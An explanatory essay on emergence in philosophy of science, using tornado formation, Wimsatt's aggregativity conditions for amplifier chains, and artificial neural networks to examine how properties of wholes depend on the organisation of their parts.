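# Emergence: how properties of a whole depend on interactions among its parts, from tornadoes to neural networks

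## What philosophers mean by emergence

Philosophers call a property of a whole emergent when it depends on the parts and yet is in some sense independent of them, and they disagree mostly about what that sense is. The usual examples are ant colonies, living cells, conscious minds and storms such as tornadoes; more recent writers add artificial neural networks. An ant colony can divide its labour among thousands of workers, which no single ant can do, and the puzzle is how the colony gets this ability when it consists only of ants.

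The cases of emergence that interest philosophers usually involve more than a sum of the parts' properties. Defining an emergent property as any property that a whole has and none of its parts has would therefore be too broad. A thousand one-gram grains make a pile that weighs one kilogram. No single grain weighs that much, so the pile's weight would count as emergent, although anyone can find it by adding. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, rejects the definition for this reason and points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards would easily satisfy it. The pile's weight is an aggregative property, meaning that it stays the same however one rearranges, swaps or regroups the parts.

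### Parts, interactions and supervenience

A traffic jam illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its parts are the cars, each with its driver. A macro-property is a property of the whole system, such as the jam's length or its slow drift backwards along the road while every car in it creeps forwards. The micro-level consists of the parts, their states and their relations. In the jam, these are the cars, their positions and speeds, and the gaps between them. An interaction is a relation in which the state of one part changes what another part does, as when one driver brakes and the driver behind brakes in response. The grains in a pile also interact by pressing on one another, but this does not affect the pile's total weight.

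The length of a traffic jam supervenes on its vehicles, which means that the length cannot differ unless something about the vehicles or their relations differs. The vehicles can differ without changing the length, as when a blue van replaces a red one of the same size. A jam of four hundred metres can consist of sixty cars or twenty-five lorries. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that many different arrangements of parts can produce the same macro-property.

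Supervenience does not settle whether reductionism is true. Shalizi, a statistician who describes himself as a reductionist, shows in his online notebook *Emergent Properties* that "supervenes on" means the same as "is a function of". Length supervenes on the arrangement of cars if each exact arrangement has only one length, though many arrangements may share a length. His proof is sound, but he is too quick to add that reductionists ask for nothing more, because some of the best-known opponents of reductionism also accept that such a function exists. C. D. Broad, the Cambridge philosopher whose 1925 work is the classic defence of emergence, thought that the parts in their arrangement completely determine the emergent property, but he denied that anyone could deduce it from them. Supervenience holds whether the function from arrangements to macro-properties follows from the ordinary laws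 that govern the parts or depends on a separate law of nature that connects the two levels.

### Dependence and autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. Dependence means that the parts determine the whole, and autonomy means that the whole still has kinds, regularities or effects of its own. The philosopher Mark Bedau uses the same two ideas and admits that both are vague.

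*Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) collects reasons to believe in both dependence and autonomy. For dependence, scientists assume that a large thing is made only of the matter of its constituents, with no soul or life-force added, and that its features depend on theirs. For autonomy, biologists and meteorologists sort things into kinds that do not appear in particle physics, and they state laws about those kinds. Large things also survive the replacement of their parts, and a person can understand a good deal about tornadoes while knowing nothing about quarks.

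The two marks, dependence and autonomy, seem to conflict. If the parts fix everything about the whole, it is hard to see how the whole could be autonomous, but if they leave something unfixed, the whole does not fully depend on them. Emergentists want to keep both marks, whereas reductionists avoid the conflict by giving up autonomy, and dualists, who hold that the mind is a separate substance, avoid it by giving up dependence.

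The reductionist's best argument here is parsimony. If particles and their laws determine every fact about cells, cats and traffic jams, the reductionist sees no reason to add those things to the list of what exists. There are only particles in various arrangements, on this account, and people speak of cats because nobody could keep track of the particles. Wilson and others reply that something can be autonomous without having anything extra. Suppose someone is thirsty and reaches for a glass. If the neurons had fired slightly differently, the person would still have been thirsty and would still have reached, so the thirst made the difference to the reaching, rather than the exact pattern of firing. On this view, the thirst is distinct from the underlying brain state because it has only some of that state's causal powers.

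This reply shows that a description in terms of thirst can identify what an effect depends on more accurately than a complete description of the neurons can. A reductionist can accept that and still deny that thirst exists as something additional to the neurons. The reply therefore helps the emergentist more on the question of explanation than on the question of what exists, which remains disputed.

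### Weak and strong emergence

Accounts of emergence fall into two families, weak and strong. Emergence is weak if the state of every particle and field at some moment, together with the basic laws of physics, is enough to fix the emergent fact, or its probability if the laws involve chance. It is strong if some further law or power is also needed. The traffic jam is weakly emergent because the same particles in the same places under the same laws would form the same jam.

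Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He cites two thought experiments. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could apparently not deduce what it is like to see red, and a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. He still thinks that duplicating a brain state in the actual world would duplicate the experience, but only because fundamental laws beyond those of physics connect the two. So on his account consciousness supervenes on the physical, as the jam's length supervenes on the cars, but the connection is weaker. The weak emergentist holds that no possible world has the same physical facts and a different macro-property, while the strong emergentist rules out only such worlds with the same laws of nature as ours, including the extra ones.

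The words "at some moment" in the test matter, for a reason Chalmers also gives. Suppose a whole had its own power to move its particles. A complete record of where every particle is at every time would already include the effects of that power, so one could read the shape of the whole from the record without knowing the power existed. One could detect the power only because the basic laws, applied to the particles' earlier positions, would predict the wrong later ones. Chalmers finds the idea coherent but knows of no compelling example. He suggests that certain interpretations of quantum measurement are the most likely place to find one.

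The evidence for strong emergence is thin. Vintiadis's encyclopedia article *Emergence* reports the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's view that strong emergence is consistent with physics but that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" that it occurs. The remaining candidates mostly concern the mind. Wilson classes many complex systems as weakly emergent, but thinks there is good reason to believe in a strongly emergent variety of free will. Her argument starts from the experience of choosing, and Chalmers's from what one can conceive or deduce. Neither argument relies on a measured departure from known physical law.

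### Three claims under one word

People who call a property emergent may mean that it is hard to predict from the parts, that it needs its own vocabulary, or that it has its own causal powers. Paul Humphreys, in a post on *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, calls these concepts inferential, conceptual and ontological emergence, and warns that people can waste much time by treating them as rival theories of one thing.

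In ordinary cases, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Describing the pressure of a gas requires its own vocabulary, since no single molecule has a pressure, but Shalizi notes that physicists can predict it from the molecules well in advance. A system can also obey strict deterministic laws and still be unpredictable, because a minute difference at the start grows into a large one later. This unpredictability doesn't require new powers, and Vintiadis gives it as an example of something unpredictable yet reducible.

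How hard a phenomenon is to predict also depends on who is predicting it. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that a phenomenon is unpredictable only relative to the theories available at the time. As a graduate student in 1990, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property", because what counts as surprising varies with the observer. That is fair for the first claim but not for the third. Whether a whole has its own power to move its parts does not depend on anyone's surprise, so even great surprise is poor evidence for strong emergence.

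The terms "weak" and "strong" are ambiguous in the same way. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is *unexpected* given the lower-level principles, while Bedau reserves the term for macro-properties that one can derive from the micro-level only by simulating it step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia's usage is broader than Bedau's, since it requires only dependence, autonomy, and that basic physics fixes everything.

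### From Mill to complex systems

Philosophers' claims about emergence have changed over time. In 1843 Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, separated effects that add up from effects that do not. A body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up where the two forces would have left it had they acted in turn. Water, however, shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, although it weighs as much as the two together. In 1875 Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents*, named the first kind of effect a resultant and the second an emergent. He tied the new word to human ignorance, calling an effect emergent when we cannot trace the steps by which its causes produced it, and he hoped that a mathematical formula might one day supply those steps. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, made the much stronger claim that some properties of wholes cannot be deduced, even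 in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts. Within a few years quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding, which had been a leading example, and molecular biology later weakened similar claims about life. Interest revived from the 1970s, when researchers discovered and built complex non-linear systems, in which effects are not proportional to their causes and simple rules can generate intricate patterns. Most of this later work concerns weak emergence.

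### Artificial neural networks

Chalmers's 1990 piece already included networks of simple computing units among its core examples of emergence. An artificial neural network is a calculation that engineers lay out as a set of connected units, usually in layers. Each unit, or artificial neuron, loosely resembles a nerve cell. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A weight is the strength of one connection, and an input raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The function's output is the unit's activation, which serves as an input to other units further on.

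A unit with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1 computes the weighted sum 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, so the activation is 0. If the first weight were 1 instead, the sum would be 3 − 2 = 1, and the activation would also be 1. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, and only the weight has changed.

Training sets the weights, which typically start as random numbers. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but not the individual weights.

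In the terms used for the traffic jam, a neural network's units are the parts, its weighted connections carry the interactions, and an ability such as recognising handwritten digits is a macro-property. Chalmers thought that such networks deserve the word "emergent" more than a conventional program does, because a programmer builds a program's complexity by hand, whereas a network gets interesting behaviour from simple mechanisms combined in simple ways. This description fits the rule for a unit and the training procedure well, but it fits the finished network less well, since a large network can contain billions of weights, which training may have organised as intricately as any program.

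## A tornado: what it is made of and what makes it one

A tornado consists of air, water and whatever dust and debris the wind has picked up, and no molecule in it is a tornado. Bedau (1997) opens *Weak Emergence* with this example because the tornado seems to follow a pattern of its own, apart from the vast number of molecules that constitute it. His second example is the mind, whose beliefs and desires presumably arise from biochemical activity among the brain's neurons. Bedau thinks such cases raise the suspicion of getting something from nothing, because the whole's dependence on its parts appears to conflict with its autonomy from them. He wants an account of emergence that removes this suspicion.

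The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the tornado to introduce dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the matter in it, but its identity does not depend on any particular piece of matter or any exact configuration. The configuration still has to be of the right kind, because the many arrangements of air that make a tornado are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Meteorologists study how air gets into the right kind of configuration and stays in it.

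### How a tornado forms

Most damaging tornadoes come from supercells, which are thunderstorms with a persistent, rotating updraft. Meteorologists divide the air in these storms into parcels, imaginary pockets of air that are small compared with the flow around them but large enough that their molecules don't have to be tracked. Parcels are more useful parts to reason about than molecules, because molecules move in all directions at hundreds of metres per second even on a calm day, and the wind is their average velocity.

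The familiar explanation begins with wind shear, a change in the wind with height. Where the wind is stronger aloft than near the ground, the air in between tends to roll about a horizontal axis, like a pencil between two palms. The storm's updraft lifts some of this rolling air and tilts its axis upright, so the updraft itself begins to turn. A difference of roughly 20 metres per second between the wind at the surface and the wind six kilometres up is typically enough, according to Markowski and Richardson's *What we know and don’t know about tornado formation* (2014). Meteorologists call this rotation a mesocyclone, and it is usually five to ten kilometres wide.

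This explanation accounts for a spinning storm but not for a tornado, which by definition touches the ground. The updraft tilts the air's spin upright only as the air rises, so the air is at least several hundred metres up before it rotates strongly about a vertical axis. *Supercell Tornadogenesis* (Fischer, Dahl and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats rotation at the ground as a separate stage with its own cause. Computer simulations indicate that the main cause is sinking air. Evaporating rain chills the air, which becomes denser and descends. Where this cold air lies beside warmer, lighter air, the difference in density makes air passing through spin about a horizontal axis. The surrounding wind tips this spin upright while the air is still descending, so the air is already rotating about a vertical axis when it reaches the ground.

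A tornado begins as weak, shapeless patches of rotation. If conditions are right, their own winds roll them up and merge them into a single vortex. Low pressure in the mesocyclone overhead draws air upwards, which stretches the rotating column, and more air flows in along the ground to replace what has risen. The inflowing air spins faster as it nears the axis, and Markowski and Richardson estimate that this step multiplies the spin by about a hundred. In the lowest few metres, friction then slows the whirling air so much that it can no longer stay on its circular path, so it rushes to the centre and turns abruptly upwards. From this point the vortex can tilt horizontally spinning air upright at its own base and no longer needs the downdraft to do so.

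Observations support much of this sequence. Fischer and colleagues combine radar records of nine tornadoes. In each, the rotation either started at or near the ground and built upwards, or strengthened at all heights within about a minute. A descending funnel cloud makes the rotation appear to build downwards, because the funnel becomes visible only after the vortex has reached a certain strength.

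Most supercells never produce a tornado. Markowski and Richardson estimate that rotation near the ground fails to reach tornado strength in perhaps 80 per cent or more of supercells, while National Geographic (2014) reports that about 30 per cent of supercells lead to a tornado. Temperature seems to be part of the reason. The sinking air has to be cold enough to produce spin, but very cold air is heavy and hard to lift again. In storms with tornadoes, the air entering the vortex is often only a few degrees colder than its surroundings, whereas the downdrafts in storms without them are often 5 to 10 °C colder. A young vortex can also drift away from the region of strongest lift, or its own falling pressure can weaken the upward pull from above.

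Meteorologists do not know how to weigh these factors for a given storm. A radar may need several minutes to scan a whole storm, and in that time the spin can grow tenfold or a hundredfold. Temperature measurements inside the important regions are rare. Ten years after Markowski and Richardson described the problem, Fischer and colleagues wrote that it was still extremely difficult to predict which storms in a favourable environment will produce tornadoes.

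This ignorance is poor evidence for strong emergence, because it mostly concerns what the air in a particular storm is doing. Simulations also give reason to think that tornadoes are weakly emergent. Fischer and colleagues discuss one that computes the air's motion at points 80 metres apart, in which scattered patches of rotation become a single vortex within five minutes. Such programs contain laws for air motion, heat and moisture, but no separate law for the formation of tornadoes. Programmers have to approximate raindrops and small-scale turbulence, and Fischer and colleagues warn that these approximations are flawed. The simulations therefore fall well short of deriving a tornado from basic physics, but they leave little that an additional law would be needed to explain.

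### Why narrowing speeds up the wind

The increase in speed is easiest to calculate for an ideal case without friction. Suppose that air circles an axis at 4 metres per second, about the pace of a jogger, at a distance of 1,000 metres. One circuit takes 26 minutes. The air then flows inwards until it is 50 metres from the axis. The force that moves it inwards points straight at the axis, so it cannot change the air's angular momentum, which for each kilogram of air is the speed of circling times the distance from the axis. That product is 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 at the start and must still be 4,000 at the end:

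speed at 50 metres = 4,000 ÷ 50 = 80 metres per second.

The air now completes a circuit in about four seconds, moving at 288 kilometres per hour. The textbook chapter *Malevolent Twist* classes tornadoes with winds this fast as violent, a category that includes only about one tornado in a hundred.

The air now moves twenty times as fast as before, so it has 400 times as much kinetic energy. The pressure force supplies the extra energy by doing work on the air as it moves inwards. Real air loses some angular momentum to friction, so 80 metres per second is an upper limit for these starting conditions.

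### How rotation maintains the low pressure

A parcel of air moves in a straight line unless something pushes it sideways. In a tornado the pressure is lower towards the axis, so the air on a parcel's outer side pushes harder than the air on its inner side, which bends the parcel's path into a circle. A parcel 50 metres from the axis moving at 80 metres per second needs an inward acceleration of 80² ÷ 50 = 128 metres per second squared, about thirteen times that of gravity. The pressure at that distance must fall by roughly 1.5 hectopascals for every metre towards the axis to supply this acceleration, compared with a normal sea-level pressure of about 1,013 hectopascals.

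The low pressure lasts, in turn, because the parcels are circling. If they stopped, the surrounding air would flow straight into the middle and fill it almost at once. While they circle, the inward push bends their paths instead of packing them into the centre. *Malevolent Twist* compares the tornado to a suction pipe with a wall of whirling air. Air enters at the bottom, where friction has slowed the rotation, but the pipe does not fill as long as the mesocyclone keeps drawing air out at the top.

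Parcels of air in a tornado interact through pressure. Each parcel responds only to the pressure immediately around it, which depends on the motion of a great many others. A single parcel sent through still air at 80 metres per second would not move in a circle. Removing one parcel from a tornado would make almost no difference, because the others would keep the pressure low.

Meteorologists often estimate the total fall in pressure with a simple model, the Rankine vortex. It has a core that turns like a solid disc, so the speed rises in proportion to the distance from the axis. Outside the core the speed falls again, in inverse proportion to the distance, which keeps speed times distance constant as in the calculation above. Adding up the pressure changes from far away to the edge of the core gives half the air's density times the square of the peak speed, and the core adds the same amount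 again. Wood, Tanamachi and White (2014), in *A Parametric Wind-Pressure Relationship for Concentric Cyclostrophic Vortices*, give the sum:

fall in pressure at the centre = density × (peak speed)².

With an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and a peak wind speed of 80 metres per second, this is 1.2 × 80² = 7,680 pascals, or about 77 hectopascals. The same model gives the values at other distances.

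| Distance from the axis (m) | Wind speed (m/s) | Time for one circuit | Pressure below the surroundings (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 26 minutes | 0.1 |
| 500 | 8 | 6.5 minutes | 0.4 |
| 100 | 40 | 16 seconds | 10 |
| 50 (edge of the core) | 80 | 4 seconds | 38 |
| 25 | 40 | 4 seconds | 67 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 77 |

The radius of the core does not appear in the formula. A wider core with the same peak speed has the same central pressure, because the pressure falls more gently but over a longer distance.

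A tornado near Manchester, South Dakota, came close to these values on 24 June 2003. *Pressure Measurements at the Ground in an F-4 Tornado* (Lee, Samaras and Young) describes how a team drove ahead of the tornado and left a squat steel cone containing instruments in its path. The tornado passed directly over the cone, and the pressure fell from 950 to 850 hectopascals. For this drop of 100 hectopascals, the formula gives a peak wind of 98 metres per second. A more detailed calculation, based on the shape of the whole pressure record, gave 92 metres per second and a core radius of 45 metres.

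Both speeds were calculated from the pressure record, so they cannot independently confirm the link between wind and pressure. Better evidence comes from an earlier comparison that Lee and colleagues cite. When a weaker tornado passed over a similar probe near Stratford, Texas, a radar measured its winds, and the speeds calculated from the pressure agreed reasonably well with the radar measurements.

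The formula does much worse on another record. Blair, Deroche and Pietrycha (2008), in *In Situ Observations of the 21 April 2007 Tulia, Texas Tornado*, report readings from a vehicle that was collecting weather data when a tornado struck it. Its instruments recorded a pressure fall of 194 hectopascals and a maximum wind of 50.4 metres per second. For that wind speed, the formula predicts a fall of only about 30 hectopascals. The vehicle may have missed the strongest winds, or the pressure reading may be wrong. Wood and colleagues treat the formula as a crude estimate and warn that instruments in tornadoes can sample too seldom or respond too slowly.

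Where the formula holds, it gives the central pressure without a simulation of the air parcels, so the pressure would not count as weakly emergent in Bedau's narrower sense. Whether a particular storm will produce a tornado is a better candidate for weak emergence.

### Scrambling and replacing the air

A thought experiment separates what a tornado consists of from what makes it a tornado. Suppose someone freezes an idealized tornado for an instant, moves every parcel of air to a random position and points it in a random direction, but leaves its speed unchanged. The air has the same total mass, average speed and kinetic energy as before, but the tornado is gone. Parcels that used to circle together now collide, nothing keeps the surrounding air out, and the low-pressure region fills within a fraction of a second. A patch of violent gusts remains and soon dies away. A random shuffle could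 in principle produce another tornado, but the chance is negligible.

The second experiment starts again with the intact tornado and replaces every parcel with another of the same mass, temperature and moisture, in the same place and with the same velocity. The tornado remains because each new parcel is subject to the same pressure difference as the old one and follows the same path. Real tornadoes also replace their air, continually but gradually. Air rising at, say, 20 metres per second climbs a kilometre in fifty seconds, while a violent tornado can last for an hour or more.

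The first experiment shows that being a tornado is a relational property. Whether a body of air is a tornado depends on where its parcels are and how they move relative to one another, so a list of their individual masses and speeds is not enough to determine it. The second experiment shows that a tornado can remain a tornado after all its parcels have been replaced.

If all the air in a tornado were replaced at once, there would still be a tornado, though arguably a new one that exactly copied the first. Whether it is the same tornado is a real question about identity over time, but the argument about the property doesn't depend on the answer. Calling it a new tornado is less convincing when the air is exchanged gradually, as in real tornadoes, because meteorologists would then have to count a new one every minute or so.

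A tornado can persist as different parcels of air replace the old ones, but the replacements must have similar physical properties. Water is more than eight hundred times as dense as air, so a Rankine vortex of water with the same peak speed would need a pressure drop of about 64,000 hectopascals. Atmospheric pressure is only about 1,000 hectopascals.

Neither experiment shows that a tornado has new powers. A written word passes the same two tests. The letters of "tea" spell "eat" in a different order, and "tea" remains the same word if someone copies it in fresh ink, but this doesn't show that words involve forces unknown to physics. Many things depend on how their parts are arranged, and a reductionist can accept both results by saying that a tornado is nothing more than air moving in a certain way.

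Neither outcome conflicts with known physics. Ordinary mechanics, applied to the parcels in their new arrangement, predicts that the scrambled air will disperse and that the replaced air will keep circling. Supervenience also holds, since the tornado disappears only when the relations among the parcels change. The two experiments do not show whether the tornado as a whole causes anything beyond what its parcels cause.

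Real tornadoes also vary in structure. *Near-Ground Pressure and Wind Measurements in Tornadoes* (Karstens, Samaras and colleagues, 2010) reports signs of structures ranging from one cell to two. In a one-celled tornado the air rises along the axis, while in a two-celled one it sinks in the middle and rises in a ring around it. Being a tornado is therefore multiply realisable in a stronger sense than the replacement experiment requires, because both the air and its pattern of motion can differ.

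### Boundaries and surroundings

The edge of a tornado is hard to locate. In the ideal case, the wind falls from 80 metres per second at 50 metres from the centre to 40 at 100 metres and 8 at 500, and no particular distance marks where the tornado stops. The visible funnel doesn't mark the edge either, because it is only the region where water vapour has condensed. Lee and colleagues estimated from video that the Manchester funnel was about 37 metres wide, less than half the width of the core they calculated from the pressure.

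Counting tornadoes can be equally hard. Some contain several smaller vortices, and some turn inside larger rotating circulations that may also contain several vortices. Wurman and Kosiba (2013) found no clear gap in size between tornadoes with multiple vortices and the larger circulations, and proposed a narrower definition of a tornado that excludes many weak, embedded vortices. Meteorologists therefore decide partly by convention how many tornadoes there are and which parcels of air belong to them. Tornadoes are still real despite this vagueness, just as mountains are real although their edges are vague.

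The state of the air parcels inside a tornado at one moment may determine how the air is rotating then, but how long the rotation lasts also depends on the surrounding storm. According to Fischer and colleagues, a mature tornado could in theory last indefinitely within its storm, because it keeps tilting new spin upright at its base. In practice, outside disturbances break it up, or the mesocyclone weakens and no longer draws air out at the top.

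Wood and colleagues calculated how much a surrounding vortex can change the pressure at a tornado's centre. A tornado with a peak wind of 100 metres per second had a central pressure drop of 117 hectopascals on its own. Inside a wider vortex with a peak wind of 25 metres per second, the drop was 144 hectopascals. The wider vortex alone would produce a drop of about 7. The remaining 20 or so arise because the pressure drop depends on the square of the combined wind, so each vortex increases the effect of the other.

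*Malevolent Twist* defines a tornado as a violent vortex that touches the ground and comes from a thunderstorm cloud. By this definition, a vortex that arose without a thunderstorm would not be a tornado, even if every parcel of air in it moved exactly as in a tornado. Whether a vortex is a tornado therefore does not supervene on its parts alone, but also depends on the storm. Bedau allows for such cases by deriving what a system will do from both the rules for its parts and its external conditions, which include the flow of parts into and out of an open system.

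## An amplifier: a test for whether arrangement matters

Scrambling the air in a tornado destroys the tornado but leaves the mass of the air unchanged. In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher Wimsatt (1997) bases his account of emergence on this kind of difference. He observes that most scientists call a property of a system emergent if it depends on how the system organises its parts. He defines a property as aggregative if organisation makes no difference to it, and as emergent to the extent that it is not aggregative.

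Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for an aggregative property:

- Rearranging and swapping: the property stays the same when parts change places or when similar parts replace them.
- Changing the number of parts: adding or removing parts may change the amount of the property, but not its kind.
- Splitting and regrouping: the property stays the same when someone divides the whole into groups of parts and puts the groups back together.
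- No cooperation or inhibition: no part raises or lowers what another part contributes to the property.

A single object can have both aggregative and emergent properties. The weight of a pile of rocks meets all four conditions, but the pile's stability does not, since the same rocks stacked in a different order may topple. A lump of uranium can fail the condition on number, because adding a little more can take it past the critical mass, at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fails the condition on cooperation because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

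An aggregative property has to meet the conditions no matter how one divides the whole into parts, which Wimsatt describes as an almost impossibly strong demand. He also suspects that the conditions overlap, and that the ones about rearranging and regrouping parts are closely linked.

### Mass and volume

Mass comes closest to passing. A kilogram of sand is still a kilogram after someone stirs it, swaps some grains for others of equal mass, or divides it into bags and pours them together again. Wimsatt treats mass as truly aggregative, though he notes that physicists now apply the conservation law to mass and energy together. When parts bind, they release energy, and the whole has slightly less mass than the separate parts. The loss is larger when the forces bind them tightly. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have when separate. When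 hydrogen burns to form water, the loss is only about two parts in ten billion.

Volume seems to meet the conditions too, as long as all the parts are the same liquid. Half a litre of water added to another half litre makes a litre. But half a litre of water and half a litre of pure alcohol make only about 0.96 litres, because the two kinds of molecule pack together more closely than either does alone. Volume therefore fails the condition on cooperation, and passes the condition on swapping only if the replacement is the same kind of substance.

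Wimsatt's own example is salt dissolved in water. He says the solution takes up less room than the water did alone. This is true of a few salts in dilute solution, such as magnesium sulphate. Table salt raises the water level, but by less than the volume of the dry crystals, so it still illustrates his point.

### A chain of amplifiers

An amplifier multiplies the size of an electrical signal. Engineers often connect several amplifying stages in a chain, with the output of each feeding into the next. In the ideal case, each stage multiplies every signal by a fixed number, and the total amplification is the product of these numbers. Stages of 2, 3 and 5 give a total of 30 in any order. Treating the first two as a single stage of 6 still gives 30, and adding a stage of 4 raises the total to 120. Wimsatt thinks the ideal chain also meets the condition on cooperation, although its stages multiply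 rather than add. On the logarithmic decibel scale, each stage adds a fixed amount.

The ideal chain passes the test only while its stages are in a single line. Suppose an engineer feeds the signal to two stages side by side, adds their outputs and sends the sum to the third. The total gain is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25 if the paired stages have gains of 2 and 3, but (2 + 5) × 3 = 21 if they have gains of 2 and 5. The single line is itself a form of organisation, though it is easy to overlook because engineers usually connect amplifiers that way.

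The order of real amplifiers can matter even in a single line, because their output is limited. Suppose stage A multiplies its input by 10 but cannot deliver more than 5 volts, while stage B multiplies its input by 0.1. If A comes first, a 1-volt signal should rise to 10 volts but stops at 5, and B reduces it to 0.5 volts. If B comes first, it reduces the signal to 0.1 volts, and A raises it back to 1 volt, well below A's limit.

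For a positive input of *x* volts, the two outputs are:

A then B: 0.1 × min(10*x*, 5) = min(*x*, 0.5)

B then A: min(10 × 0.1*x*, 5) = min(*x*, 5)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets.

| Input (V) | Output without a limit (V) | Output, A then B (V) | Output, B then A (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
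| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The order makes no difference up to 0.5 volts, so an engineer who tested the chain only on weak signals would wrongly conclude that its amplification was aggregative.

Neither stage changes how the other responds to a given voltage, so measurements of each stage alone still hold in the chain. Wimsatt therefore says that a chain of non-linear amplifiers fails the condition on rearrangement but meets the one on cooperation. This is debatable, since he also calls the cooperation condition the linearity condition and writes elsewhere in the paper that non-linear systems violate it. On either reading, the chain's amplification is not aggregative.

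### The tornado under the same conditions

The mass of a tornado's air is aggregative, or very nearly aggregative, but being a tornado is not. As the two thought experiments showed, a tornado survives when its air is replaced like for like, but not when the air is randomly rearranged. It can also lose a few parcels of air, but it would end if it lost enough of them. And a bucketful of its air is not a small tornado, though a bucketful of water is a small volume of water.

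The tornado also fails the condition on regrouping. If someone could cut it into four upright quarters and carry them apart, the surrounding air would rush into the low-pressure core from the open sides, and pushing the quarters back together would not restore the vortex. It fails the condition on cooperation too, because the air parcels together maintain the pressure difference that bends each parcel's path.

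The table compares the tornado with Wimsatt's verdicts on the other examples. He adds a question mark to his verdict on regrouping real amplifiers.

| Condition | Mass | Volume | Ideal amplifiers in a line | Real amplifiers in a line | Being a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging and swapping | Passes | Passes with restrictions | Passes | Fails | Passes only for like-for-like replacement |
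| Changing the number of parts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes only for small changes |
| Splitting and regrouping | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| No cooperation or inhibition | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

### Explaining a whole by its organised parts

An engineer who knows what each stage does and how they are wired together can work out the chain's output for any input. The amplification is fully explained, but it is still emergent in Wimsatt's sense because it depends on the order of the stages. Broad would not have called it emergent, because an engineer can deduce it.

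Wimsatt makes the same point with an electronic oscillator, a circuit in which the current swings back and forth. It can be built from a coil, a capacitor and a resistor, connected to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate the circuit's frequency from the properties of the parts using a standard theory. If emergence required irreducibility, the oscillator would not count as a case of emergence, though Wimsatt thinks it is intuitively a clear one.

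Whether such an explanation counts as reductive depends on what reductionists may cite. The list "one stage A, one stage B" determines the output only when combined with the order of the stages. Shalizi argues that if reductionists may cite only the properties of the parts, emergent properties certainly exist but are harmless. If they may also cite relations among the parts, an emergent property would refute universal reductionism, but he does not see how anyone could establish that one exists. In *Emergence: logical, functional and dynamical*, Mitchell (2012) rejects the presumption that the properties of the simplest components alone can explain every complex system. This is compatible with Wimsatt's view, because his reductive explanations include the interactions among the parts.

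Philosophers call an explanation of this kind mechanistic. It identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour of the whole. Wimsatt stresses that it need not be a deduction from laws. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, has proposed a test for which parts belong in such an explanation. Roughly, a part belongs if changing it changes what the whole does and making the whole work changes what the part does. Unlike the paint on the amplifier's case, stage A passes, because lowering its limit can change the chain's output and sending a signal through the chain changes the voltage in stage A.

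An engineer sets the order of an amplifier's stages, and it stays fixed. In a flock of birds or an ant colony, the arrangement arises from the members' interactions and keeps changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mitchell's work on such self-organising groups as a more positive way to describe non-aggregative properties than listing the conditions they fail. A mechanistic explanation of a flock has to show what the formation does and how the birds' responses to one another produce and maintain it.

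Some properties also depend on conditions outside the system, as a tornado depends on its storm. Wimsatt says that an explanation of such a property fails if it is limited to the original system, but may succeed if the system is expanded to include the relevant surroundings. He warns that researchers often expand the system without saying so, and then claim more success for the original reduction than it deserves.

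### Whether nearly everything is emergent

Very few properties meet all four conditions. According to Wimsatt, the known aggregative properties are all conserved physical quantities, such as momentum and electric charge. Almost every property of almost every object then counts as emergent, and critics can object that such a broad term is not very informative.

The conditions exclude some trivial cases, such as the weight of a pile of grains, but not Chalmers's filing cabinet, whose drawers slide only if someone has assembled it correctly.

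Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, also treats emergence as compatible with reduction, but he proposes a stricter criterion. A property counts as new only if it has new causal powers that correspond to new laws. New laws are hard to distinguish from old laws applied to a new arrangement. For example, with stage A first, the output of the chain never exceeds 0.5 volts. This is true of the chain and of neither stage alone, but it follows from how the two stages work and their order.

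Wimsatt concedes that critics may fairly call his notion of emergence very weak. He replies that it matches how most scientists he knows classify particular cases, and that these scientists want to keep both emergence and reductionism. He is more interested in which conditions fail, and by how much, than in the label. For instance, an engineer who accepts an error of 10 per cent can ignore the limit on stage A for inputs up to about 0.55 volts, whichever stage comes first.

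He also argues that people often assume a property is aggregative when it is not. He imagines a chequerboard with air at 0 °C above half the squares and at 50 °C above the others. A fruit fly three millimetres long can safely cross ten-millimetre squares, because its body averages the temperatures to about 25 °C. On ten-metre squares, it would die or suffer badly before reaching the other side. Both boards have equal areas of hot and cold, so a formula that includes only the proportions cannot predict the fly's survival on both.

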